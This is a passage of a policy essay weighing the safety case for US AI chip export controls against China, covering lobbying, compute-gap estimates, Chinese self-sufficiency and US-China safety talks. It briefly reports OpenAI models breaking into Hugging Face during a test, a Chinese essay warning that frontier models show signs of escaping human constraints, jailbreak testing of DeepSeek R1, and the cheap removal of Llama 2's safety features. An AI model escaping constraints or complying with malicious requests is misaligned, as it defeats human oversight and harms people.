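The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, fits this critique better than the controls already in force. According to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, it would have required chipmakers to meet American demand before shipping chips to countries under arms embargoes, including China. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the bill's stated aim that American customers should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". CSIS objected that the bill would cover even older chips that posed no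 threat to national security. Priority access is a commercial benefit, and it improves safety only if the buyers who get it are more careful than those who have to wait.

### Companies on both sides

Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the GAIN AI Act, while Google and Meta took no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Nvidia opposed it. The bill's supporters also favoured exempting "trusted entities" from export licences, the market news site investingLive reported in *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). The exemption would make it easier for big cloud companies to run data centres abroad.

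*Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) describes how the companies divided again in 2026 over three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licences for sales to adversaries, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, asked Congress to drop all three. Anthropic supported them and left the association in September.

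CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a nearly $10.5 million campaign to keep the Chinese market open, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

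These positions mostly match what each company sells. Nvidia loses revenue when it cannot sell to China, cloud companies compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amodei denied a related charge, that the company had lobbied to ban open-weight models. Anthropic's willingness to quit a trade association and to call for binding tests of its own models is weak evidence of sincerity, because an established company can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than a new one.

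Companies in the industry therefore do not share a single motive, and AI Now calls export controls a double-edged sword because they closed a huge market to Nvidia and Oracle. This split does little to reassure critics of concentrated power. The trade association complained that the 2026 bills would hurt US dominance in global markets. Lifting the controls would give more developers access to compute, but it would also strengthen Nvidia, which already sells most of the world's AI chips.

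### Whose security?

A measure can improve one state's national security while damaging international security, the safety of states together. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes steps to defend itself, others see them as aggression and respond, and an arms race leaves everyone less safe.

Chip controls can serve two purposes. One is to keep chips from a terrorist group, which would benefit almost every country. The other is to keep a lead "as large as possible", the aim Jake Sullivan set in 2022. Only one side can have that lead, so someone who argues that it makes the whole world safer when America holds it needs a further premise, such as Amodei's expectation that a coalition of democracies would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it.

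Third countries may also become less safe. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how a state can lose access to frontier AI for its cyber defence while attackers keep systems that are nearly as good. The argument is about access to finished models, but a country with few chips cannot easily train a replacement.

The security dilemma is a weaker objection to chip controls if China's leaders want dominance whatever the United States does. The dilemma arises when each side would be content with safety but mistakes the other's caution for a bid for dominance. If China's leaders do want dominance, American restraint would not reassure them, and the United States might lose its lead.

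### Is a democratic leader the lesser danger?

Defenders of the controls reply that wide access to compute also empowers dictators and criminals. This is a good reply about dictators only if the controls actually keep compute from them and they could not do similar harm with what they already have. The reply is less convincing for criminals. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who used $200 and a single GPU to remove the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model that anyone could download. Export controls on data-centre chips will not stop someone who needs only one GPU. The controls could help indirectly by slowing Chinese developers who publish powerful models, but they do not restrict American developers such as Meta.

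A more ambitious defence is that someone will lead in AI and a democracy is the least dangerous candidate. This depends on the leader remaining democratic while it holds unprecedented power, which the work on AI-enabled coups calls into question. It also depends on elections and courts protecting people who cannot use them, such as Brazilians, who cannot help to vote out an American president who abuses AI.

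Amodei accepts part of this objection. According to The Decoder, the central demand of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He has also proposed that autonomous weapons be required to respond to court orders and legislation.

The critics' own argument assumes that several centres of power would restrain one another, but those powers might instead race, or each repress its own people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that wide diffusion raises doubts about whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities, and concludes that "neither pattern is automatically safe". Some critics would prefer several countries to share control of the chips. Critics who would accept an American lead still have reason to want legal limits on it in advance, because a government with decisive control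 over AI would have little reason to agree to them.

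## What is the safety case for chip controls, and how well does it hold?

Defenders of chip controls offer four arguments that the controls make AI less dangerous. The arguments rest on different premises, so evidence against one often doesn't weaken the others. For example, even if the controls did nothing to bring the United States and China to an agreement, they could still keep useful chips from the Chinese army.

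### The four arguments

The simplest safety argument for chip controls is that if fewer developers can build dangerous AI, there is less chance that one of them will be careless or malicious. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by someone who works on the controls, makes this argument by analogy with nuclear weapons. Its author would like countries to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and to cooperate on reactors and waste, but would choose the limits if only one were possible. The argument assumes that dangerous AI needs a great deal of compute, that the controls keep some developers from getting it, and that the developers who remain are at least as careful as those shut out.

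In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei argued that a lead over China would give the United States time for safety work. If the two countries were neck and neck, he said, both would keep pushing the technology forward, but with a two-year lead the United States could take six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead. Amodei prefers to rely on holding China back rather than speeding up, because speeding up uses the time that safety work needs. His argument assumes that the controls produce a lead long enough to be useful and that whoever has it will use some of it for safety.

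A third argument is that chip controls give the United States leverage. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic, describes a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the United States can use that lead to press China to cooperate on AI governance. A government that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept limits on it than one that expects to win. This works only if China wants what the United States is withholding and the United States is willing to bargain for safety commitments.

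Finally, the controls may deny compute to a state that would use it for repression and war. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) argues that AI lets governments track and coerce particular people by combining voice recordings, biometric scans, locations, purchases and medical records. The same precision is changing warfare, and Feith cites Israel's strikes on individual Iranian military and nuclear leaders. The argument depends on the Chinese authorities being unable to do these things well enough with the chips they already have.

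The arguments about a lead and about leverage work only if the United States stays well ahead of China. Defenders who use them therefore accept much of what critics say about the controls' effect, which is that they entrench American dominance, and have to show that this dominance is worth having. The argument about fewer developers does not in principle require an American winner, but somebody must choose which developers may continue. The Silicon Ranch essay admits that people who want fewer hands on powerful AI "cannot agree who those people should be".

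### Why a selfish motive does not refute the safety case

A chip control can prevent a disaster whatever the motives of the officials who approved it, just as a lighthouse that a shipowner funds only to protect its own fleet also helps other ships avoid the rocks. Critics often respond to the safety arguments by pointing out that the United States gains from the controls, but this does little to refute those arguments. Silicon Ranch accepts that safety researchers, China hawks and protectionists support the controls for different reasons, and argues that these differences do not reduce the controls' value for safety.

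Officials' motives still help predict what they will do next. If they mainly want national advantage, they will probably keep a control that provides it even if the control does nothing for safety, and relax one that improves safety at a commercial cost. A critic who establishes this motive therefore gives reason to doubt that the controls will keep reducing risk, even if they reduce it now.

The reply also does not answer the claim that safety language legitimates American dominance. That claim could be true even if the controls work perfectly, and their success might strengthen it. A Dutch official who agrees to stop sales of chipmaking equipment because the safety argument is sound helps to maintain American dominance just as much as one who has been misled. To answer the critics, a defender would have to show that the people whom the controls exclude could reasonably accept the terms,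 which is different from showing that the controls reduce risk.

### How large is the gap in chips?

All four arguments assume that the controls keep large amounts of compute from China, and there is good evidence that they do. Epoch AI compares the output of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, by converting each company's output into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing performance. Its *Geopolitics of AI* also estimates where the chips end up and the size of large data centres.

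| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's new AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI chips from the leading company, 2026 | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 1.5 million (Huawei) |
| The same chips in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |
| A very large data centre, in H100-equivalents | Roughly 1.2 million (Colossus 2, Tennessee) | 81,000 (Horinger, Inner Mongolia) |

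Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about a seventh as powerful on paper, so the total computing power it produces is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the share is only 6%. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output is 1–2% of the American total.

These figures compare the chips' rated performance. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider. Its large systems, which join 384 chips into one fast network, make up some of the difference. Counts of Chinese production also omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips that smugglers bring in, which Epoch AI thinks made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

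A country can build a dangerous model with less compute than its rival has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for a single developer to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips. It predicts that the requirement will reach millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continues, and that a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will then no longer be enough. The requirement has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

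### Why are Chinese models only months behind?

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap between chips. In May 2026, Anthropic said the best American systems were "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. By late November, after the United States had restricted rented compute, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months.

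Anthropic attributes the closeness to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, foreign data centres and the distillation of American models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives more credit to engineering. It argues that much of developers' progress now comes from better algorithms and model designs, so a policy centred on hardware will become less and less effective.

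A model from the Chinese company Meituan, LongCat 2.0, shows how much design can save. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates its training compute with a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns from. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. With 35 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Using every parameter for each token would have taken 33 times as many operations.

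However, American developers can use the same designs on far more chips, and Anthropic points out that finding efficiency improvements takes many experiments, which also need compute. Efficiency therefore lets Chinese developers do more with the chips they have, but it does not cancel the American advantage. LongCat performs well below the leading systems.

Chinese developers complain of compute shortages. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that compute was the one thing keeping China's top developers from catching up. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) more cautiously describes the leaked file as a document "claiming to be the transcript". The file is probably genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding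 pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round within days, and Liang was reportedly frustrated that the private discussion had become public.

EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that in November Tencent said its next model would be late and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. Executives raising money for chips or explaining a delay have some reason to stress the shortage. But their accounts agree with the production figures, and public companies are reluctant to tell shareholders to expect slower growth.

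The controls have therefore slowed Chinese developers, but there is little sign that they have reduced the number of developers. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, that could build models at or near the frontier. Since then Moonshot, another Chinese company, has released Kimi K3, which some Western commentators also place at the frontier. This weakens the argument that the controls improve safety by limiting the number of developers. A defender can reply that there would be even more developers without the controls, which is likely but hard to measure.

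### Would the United States spend a lead on safety?

Amodei's example assumed a lead of two years. If a country spends six months of its lead on safety, a nine-month lead shrinks to three months and a six-month lead disappears. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the US government stops smuggling, distillation and the use of foreign data centres. The November 2026 rule addresses the data centres, but its effect on models will take time to appear.

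There is one good example of a developer using a lead of months for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had already had an equally capable model, attackers might have found some of those bugs first. However, this example concerns misuse rather than loss of control, and Anthropic chose to delay wider access voluntarily.

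The chip controls do not require anyone to make such a decision. The United States may instead use its lead to develop AI faster, and some supporters of the controls want it to. CSIS describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half would "catapult the United States toward artificial general intelligence". Feith told senators that strict export controls were consistent with light regulation at home. Anthropic's *2028* paper warns that a close race would discourage safety work, but it also calls for faster adoption of AI and more exports of American systems, and it does not propose using any of the lead to slow down.

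American companies also race one another, and a lead over China does not relieve that pressure. Amodei answered that a single law can bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, whereas no law can bind both the United States and China. This is a good reason to think safety is easier to arrange inside one country. But much of the safety benefit would then come from domestic regulation, and chip controls would only make it easier to regulate without falling behind China.

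Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would change the outcome of the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, the United States can adopt them now, whatever China does, and chip controls are less necessary for safety. The argument is plausible for light measures such as testing, but less so for a six-month halt.

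The case for an American lead is better supported where it rests on differences in practice. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these companies and the centre belongs to a rival government, but the difference is too large to dismiss on those grounds. It is evidence about protection against misuse, and does not show that American developers would be better at controlling a system much more capable than themselves.

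### What could the leverage buy?

If the United States needs its lead for safety, it cannot trade away the controls that protect that lead, which weakens the argument that the controls give it leverage. It could offer to relax them partially, or hope that China would agree without a trade because it expects to lose. But a country that is losing may refuse an agreement that would keep it permanently behind.

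China's government also seems to want American chips less than Chinese companies do. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, notes that Chinese state guidance warned against relying on American chips even after Washington had allowed some sales. FDD concludes that Beijing would "pocket any export control relaxation". FDD uses this to argue against selling chips to gain influence, but the point equally weakens the idea that China would accept a safety agreement in exchange for chips.

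When the United States traded away restrictions in London in 2025, it received metals in return and no commitments on AI. Amodei told ChinaTalk that two competing superpowers would not give up or pause AI without truly convincing evidence that it endangered them both. Leverage might help to settle the terms once such evidence exists, but until then more leverage is unlikely to produce an agreement, even if the controls do not make China less willing to talk.

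### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics often say that the controls will create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their money and engineering effort improve Huawei's products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China because official Nvidia exports paused. Chinese chip designers turned to domestic suppliers after the November 2026 rule, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Chen (2026), in the state newspaper article *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had products ready to run a new SenseTime model on the day it came out that month.

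Defenders reply that China wanted its own chips long before the controls. FDD notes that China created its national chip investment fund in 2014 and set targets for the industry in its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls on those products. This history shows that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, but not that Alibaba or DeepSeek would have bought Huawei's chips while they could get better ones. The controls have given Huawei their business.

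A better reply, from IFP, is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet existing demand because the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI says the main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Much of Huawei's 2026 output depends on old stocks of foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out this year.

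Chinese memory production is growing fast, but that alone will not be enough for Huawei to match Nvidia's compute by 2028. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives a gap of about 100 to 1, so Huawei would produce about 1% of Nvidia's compute if it used only Chinese memory.

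China can nevertheless train large models without American chips. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic processors. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could complete the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. The final run may be a fifth or less of the total work, because developers first have to test many designs. Cunningham concludes that China is approaching "practical self-sufficiency", though this requires a lot of chips, time and engineering.

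The controls probably hasten Chinese self-sufficiency, but those on chipmaking equipment limit how far it can go this decade. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but called that timescale "almost irrelevant" because he expected the important contest to take place by 2030. CSIS is more cautious and warns that China could find a way around today's manufacturing methods, just as it took the lead in electric vehicles without having mastered petrol engines.

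### What China can do with the chips it has

Denying compute for repression is harder than slowing the development of frontier models. Huawei's chips are weakest at training. Cunningham estimates that matching one GB300 takes eight to ten of them for training, but only three to five for running a finished model. Huawei's newest chip also uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300. Surveillance and drone control mostly involve running finished models, so chip controls hinder them less.

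Anthropic's examples support the same conclusion. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications, and its armed forces have already deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. More compute would allow the state to do these things more thoroughly and with fewer people. But an authoritarian government can give its police and army priority for scarce chips and leave companies and universities to bear the shortage. FDD defends the more modest claim that the controls delay the military use of AI and make it more expensive, which is more plausible than the claim that they prevent it.

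Chip controls also cannot recall a model once it has been released for anyone to download. Lawfare reports that the day after the United States restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any company download and run it.

Chip controls can still delay the point at which the next dangerous ability becomes publicly available. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, an ability that first appears in an American model should appear in a downloadable Chinese model about nine months later, provided they publish their best work. That gives defenders some time to repair software or prepare in other ways. Anthropic observes that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models private, which would lengthen the delay. However, the controls do not cover open models from American companies.

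### How near is superintelligence?

The value of the controls depends on when AI might greatly surpass people. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman that chip policy should depend on whether AI progress accelerates towards superintelligence or stalls. If it accelerates, the leader will be hard for a rival to imitate, and Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every part of the supply chain. If it stalls, according to Brookings, the controls mostly shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies.

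Brookings favoured looser controls because it judged that AI progress had reached a plateau. That judgement was out of date within two months, when Mythos Preview appeared, and forecasters have since moved their dates for advanced AI much closer. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

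If these forecasts are right, the objection about Chinese self-sufficiency is much weaker, because Huawei cannot catch up by 2028. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that short timelines make it too late for policies on chip production to matter, but after discussion with readers its author accepted that export controls probably would. Export controls can work faster than new factories because refusing a shipment affects a developer's plans at once, although chips already in China will keep running.

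Shorter forecasts for superintelligence weaken the argument about leverage, because governments rarely negotiate and verify arms agreements within a year or two. They both strengthen and weaken the argument about a lead. When AI speeds up AI research, a nine-month lead represents far more progress, so it is more valuable. But a six-month halt for safety also gives up far more progress, so the leader will be more tempted to skip it. The nearer superintelligence is, the more the safety case depends on how American companies and officials use their lead, and the less time there is to get them to make promises about how they will use it.

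## Do the controls make cooperation with China on AI safety harder?

If developers anywhere could lose control of advanced AI, the United States and China share an interest in preventing it. Critics say chip controls make cooperation harder because Chinese officials and researchers come to see "AI safety" as a reason for keeping China behind. This claim is easier to test than claims about motive or legitimation because the evidence would be visible, such as cancelled meetings or researchers refusing to collaborate. Some defenders predict the opposite, that a shortage of chips will give China more reason to negotiate.

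### Are export controls "AI safety"?

Zilan Qian made the critics' case in the essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply published by Silicon Ranch, Qian argues that Americans who treat export controls and AI safety as the same thing offend their Chinese counterparts and lose chances to work with them on other safety problems. Qian describes researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, or assumed that they supported it. Qian asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research, and quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position.

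The reply accepts most of this, and traces the researchers' mistake to a tempting argument:

1. Everyone, whatever their nationality, wants to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity.
2. The spread of advanced AI increases that risk, and export controls limit the spread.
3. Everyone should therefore support export controls.

The conclusion leaves out the question of who "gets to hold the keys". Both writers agree that the controls create winners and losers and that Americans should not expect Chinese researchers to welcome the controls.

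Silicon Ranch and Qian disagree about whether the controls still count as safety. Silicon Ranch thinks they do if they reduce the risk, regardless of who loses out, while Qian is concerned with how the label affects people who hear it. Both could be right, because a control might prevent a disaster even if "safety" is a poor way to describe it to a Chinese colleague.

They also disagree about how much harm the controls do. Silicon Ranch says the controls only slightly hinder engagement with China, partly because different organisations handle controls and engagement. The US government and RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, lead the engagement. The reply adds that some joint work on companies' safety frameworks succeeded while the controls were in force, and that Chinese companies and officials have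 their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

The point about separate organisations no longer holds for the US government. The Treasury helped write the November 2026 rule on rented compute, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, has led the recent AI talks with China. Anthropic also works on both controls and cooperation. It campaigns for tighter controls, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international agreements on AI that governments could verify.

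Silicon Ranch also concedes that controls which stop China from developing frontier models "unnecessarily hamper engagement", because the models of the time seemed well below the threshold for danger. The author would prefer to restrict chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power, with some monitoring for dangerous uses. The November 2026 rule instead restricted rentals. By the reply's reasoning, this should have harmed engagement further, though models have also become more dangerous since, which gives the United States a better reason for the restriction.

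### How Chinese media report American arguments

If the controls had discredited American arguments about AI safety in China, Chinese writers would probably dismiss or attack those arguments. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports a study that looked for such reactions. Its author, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four essays:

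- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which wants the United States to stay dominant through an AI Manhattan Project.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a scenario of a race between the United States and China.
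- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Amodei, on the main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them.

The last two drew the most coverage, with more than 20 articles each. Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on what the essays said. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant", although he supports chip controls and the essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

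Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. Some writers removed the subject. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party with "large state entities". According to the study, the most likely explanation is self-censorship, since the original essays are freely available in China and some sources discussed the subject openly. Editors may also have judged that their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

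These omissions make the friendly coverage hard to interpret. Readers may have liked Amodei's essay partly because they never saw the passages most likely to offend them. An editor who resented those passages might also have cut them rather than repeat them in order to attack them. When Amodei wrote about export controls in January 2025, Chinese engineers widely shared a rebuttal. A neutral reception for an essay on AI risk therefore does not imply a neutral view of chip controls.

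The study also makes no comparison with coverage from before October 2022 and does not examine whether anyone would work with Americans. But it does show that an American who supports chip controls can still be taken seriously in China on the dangers of AI, which counts against the idea that the controls have discredited the whole subject.

### Talks and controls since 2023

Governments have kept meeting as the controls have changed. The table starts with the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

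| Period | US chip controls | Talks involving the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tighter performance thresholds | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks two weeks later; Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| May 2024 | October 2023 rules in force | Officials discuss AI risks in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory | Two weeks earlier, Biden and Xi agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
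| January 2025–January 2026 | AI Diffusion Rule issued, then dropped; some chip sales to China allowed | Talks mainly about trade |
| September 2026 | Xi asks for looser controls | Agreement on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented compute | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen three days later |

The Shenzhen meeting is the clearest test, because the new rule came out just as Trump was travelling to China (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, The Korea Times, 2026). The next day China accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to take any necessary countermeasures (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The meeting still went ahead, and Xi used it to call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes,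 2026). China sometimes breaks off talks to punish the United States. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but it chose not to suspend AI talks over the chip controls.

Other evidence supports the critics better. Chinese officials used part of the Geneva meeting to complain about US restrictions on China's AI industry, and the next formal session seems to have come more than two years later. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China's commerce ministry called that September 2026 session the countries' first AI dialogue, despite the Geneva meeting. The dialogue resumed after Washington had allowed some chip sales to China, as critics would expect. However, there had also been a change of president and a trade war, and either could explain the gap.

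One of Xi's main requests at the September summit was that the United States loosen the chip controls. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel anyway, and less than two months later the United States tightened the controls. Chinese leaders evidently thought the talks were worth having without a concession on chips.

The results so far are modest. The September agreement lets each country alert the other to serious AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The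 Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said after the Shenzhen talks that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

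The talks have also depended on the wider relationship. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September session took place during trade consultations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders had tariffs, farm exports and Iran to discuss in Shenzhen. They might have met even if neither had wanted to talk about AI, so their meeting is weak evidence of trust on AI safety.

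### A warning in the party's journal

On 16 November 2026, the day the United States announced its limits on rented compute, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people intended and could even threaten human survival. The author also writes that no country can manage such risks alone.

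Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The journal's website had already raised the subject in July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which said that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk. The commentary blamed weak American AI regulation and did not mention chips.

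The November essay does blame export controls. It says that "certain countries" have treated AI too broadly as a security matter and repeatedly imposed unilateral controls. It argues that these controls, along with exclusive clubs that bypass the UN, have reduced trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

This nearly states the critics' claim outright, but China wants looser controls and so has a reason to say that they obstruct safety work. The essay also attributes weak cooperation partly to slow negotiations, competing forums and incompatible national rules. Its warning that AI may threaten human survival gives China a strong reason to cooperate whatever happens with chips, since a government that believes this would harm itself by withholding help to punish Washington.

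The essay's last part, which Qiushi's website republished on 27 November, recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Joint work on loss of control over AI would presumably come much later, possibly too late if AI advances as fast as the essay warns it might.

### What the record leaves out

Chip controls have not prevented the US and Chinese governments from talking about AI. The record of those talks cannot establish what they would have achieved without the controls, because nobody can observe the agreements that officials never proposed or the information they decided not to share. Critics could therefore be right that the controls have made the talks shallower.

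The controls could make cooperation harder even if nobody resented them. Joint testing requires developers to show outsiders what their models can do, and checking limits on training might require them to disclose where their chips are. Chinese developers that revealed smuggled or rented chips would risk losing them, so even a company that shared American worries about AI would have good reason to keep its hardware secret.

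However, something other than the controls may be limiting the talks. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. That aim also helps explain the chip controls. If it is the reason the talks are shallow, lifting the controls would not by itself produce a deeper agreement.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It identified other obstacles to cooperation, including uncertainty about the future of the equivalent US body, the Trump administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities over its dangers, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Chip controls are only one part of that hawkishness.

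The two countries also mean different things by safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warns against treating the pledge as proof of a shared view. Ten of the signatories contributed to Chinese safety standards that list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The standards also cover some dangers that foreign researchers recognise, but an agreement to make models "safe" could still commit the two sides to different things.

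### Trust between researchers

Qian's examples are about individuals, and a record of summits is little evidence of how individuals will act. Governments can negotiate with people they distrust because both sides want something. Researchers usually have more freedom to refuse, and one who suspects that a conversation about safety is really about restricting their country's access to chips can stop taking part.

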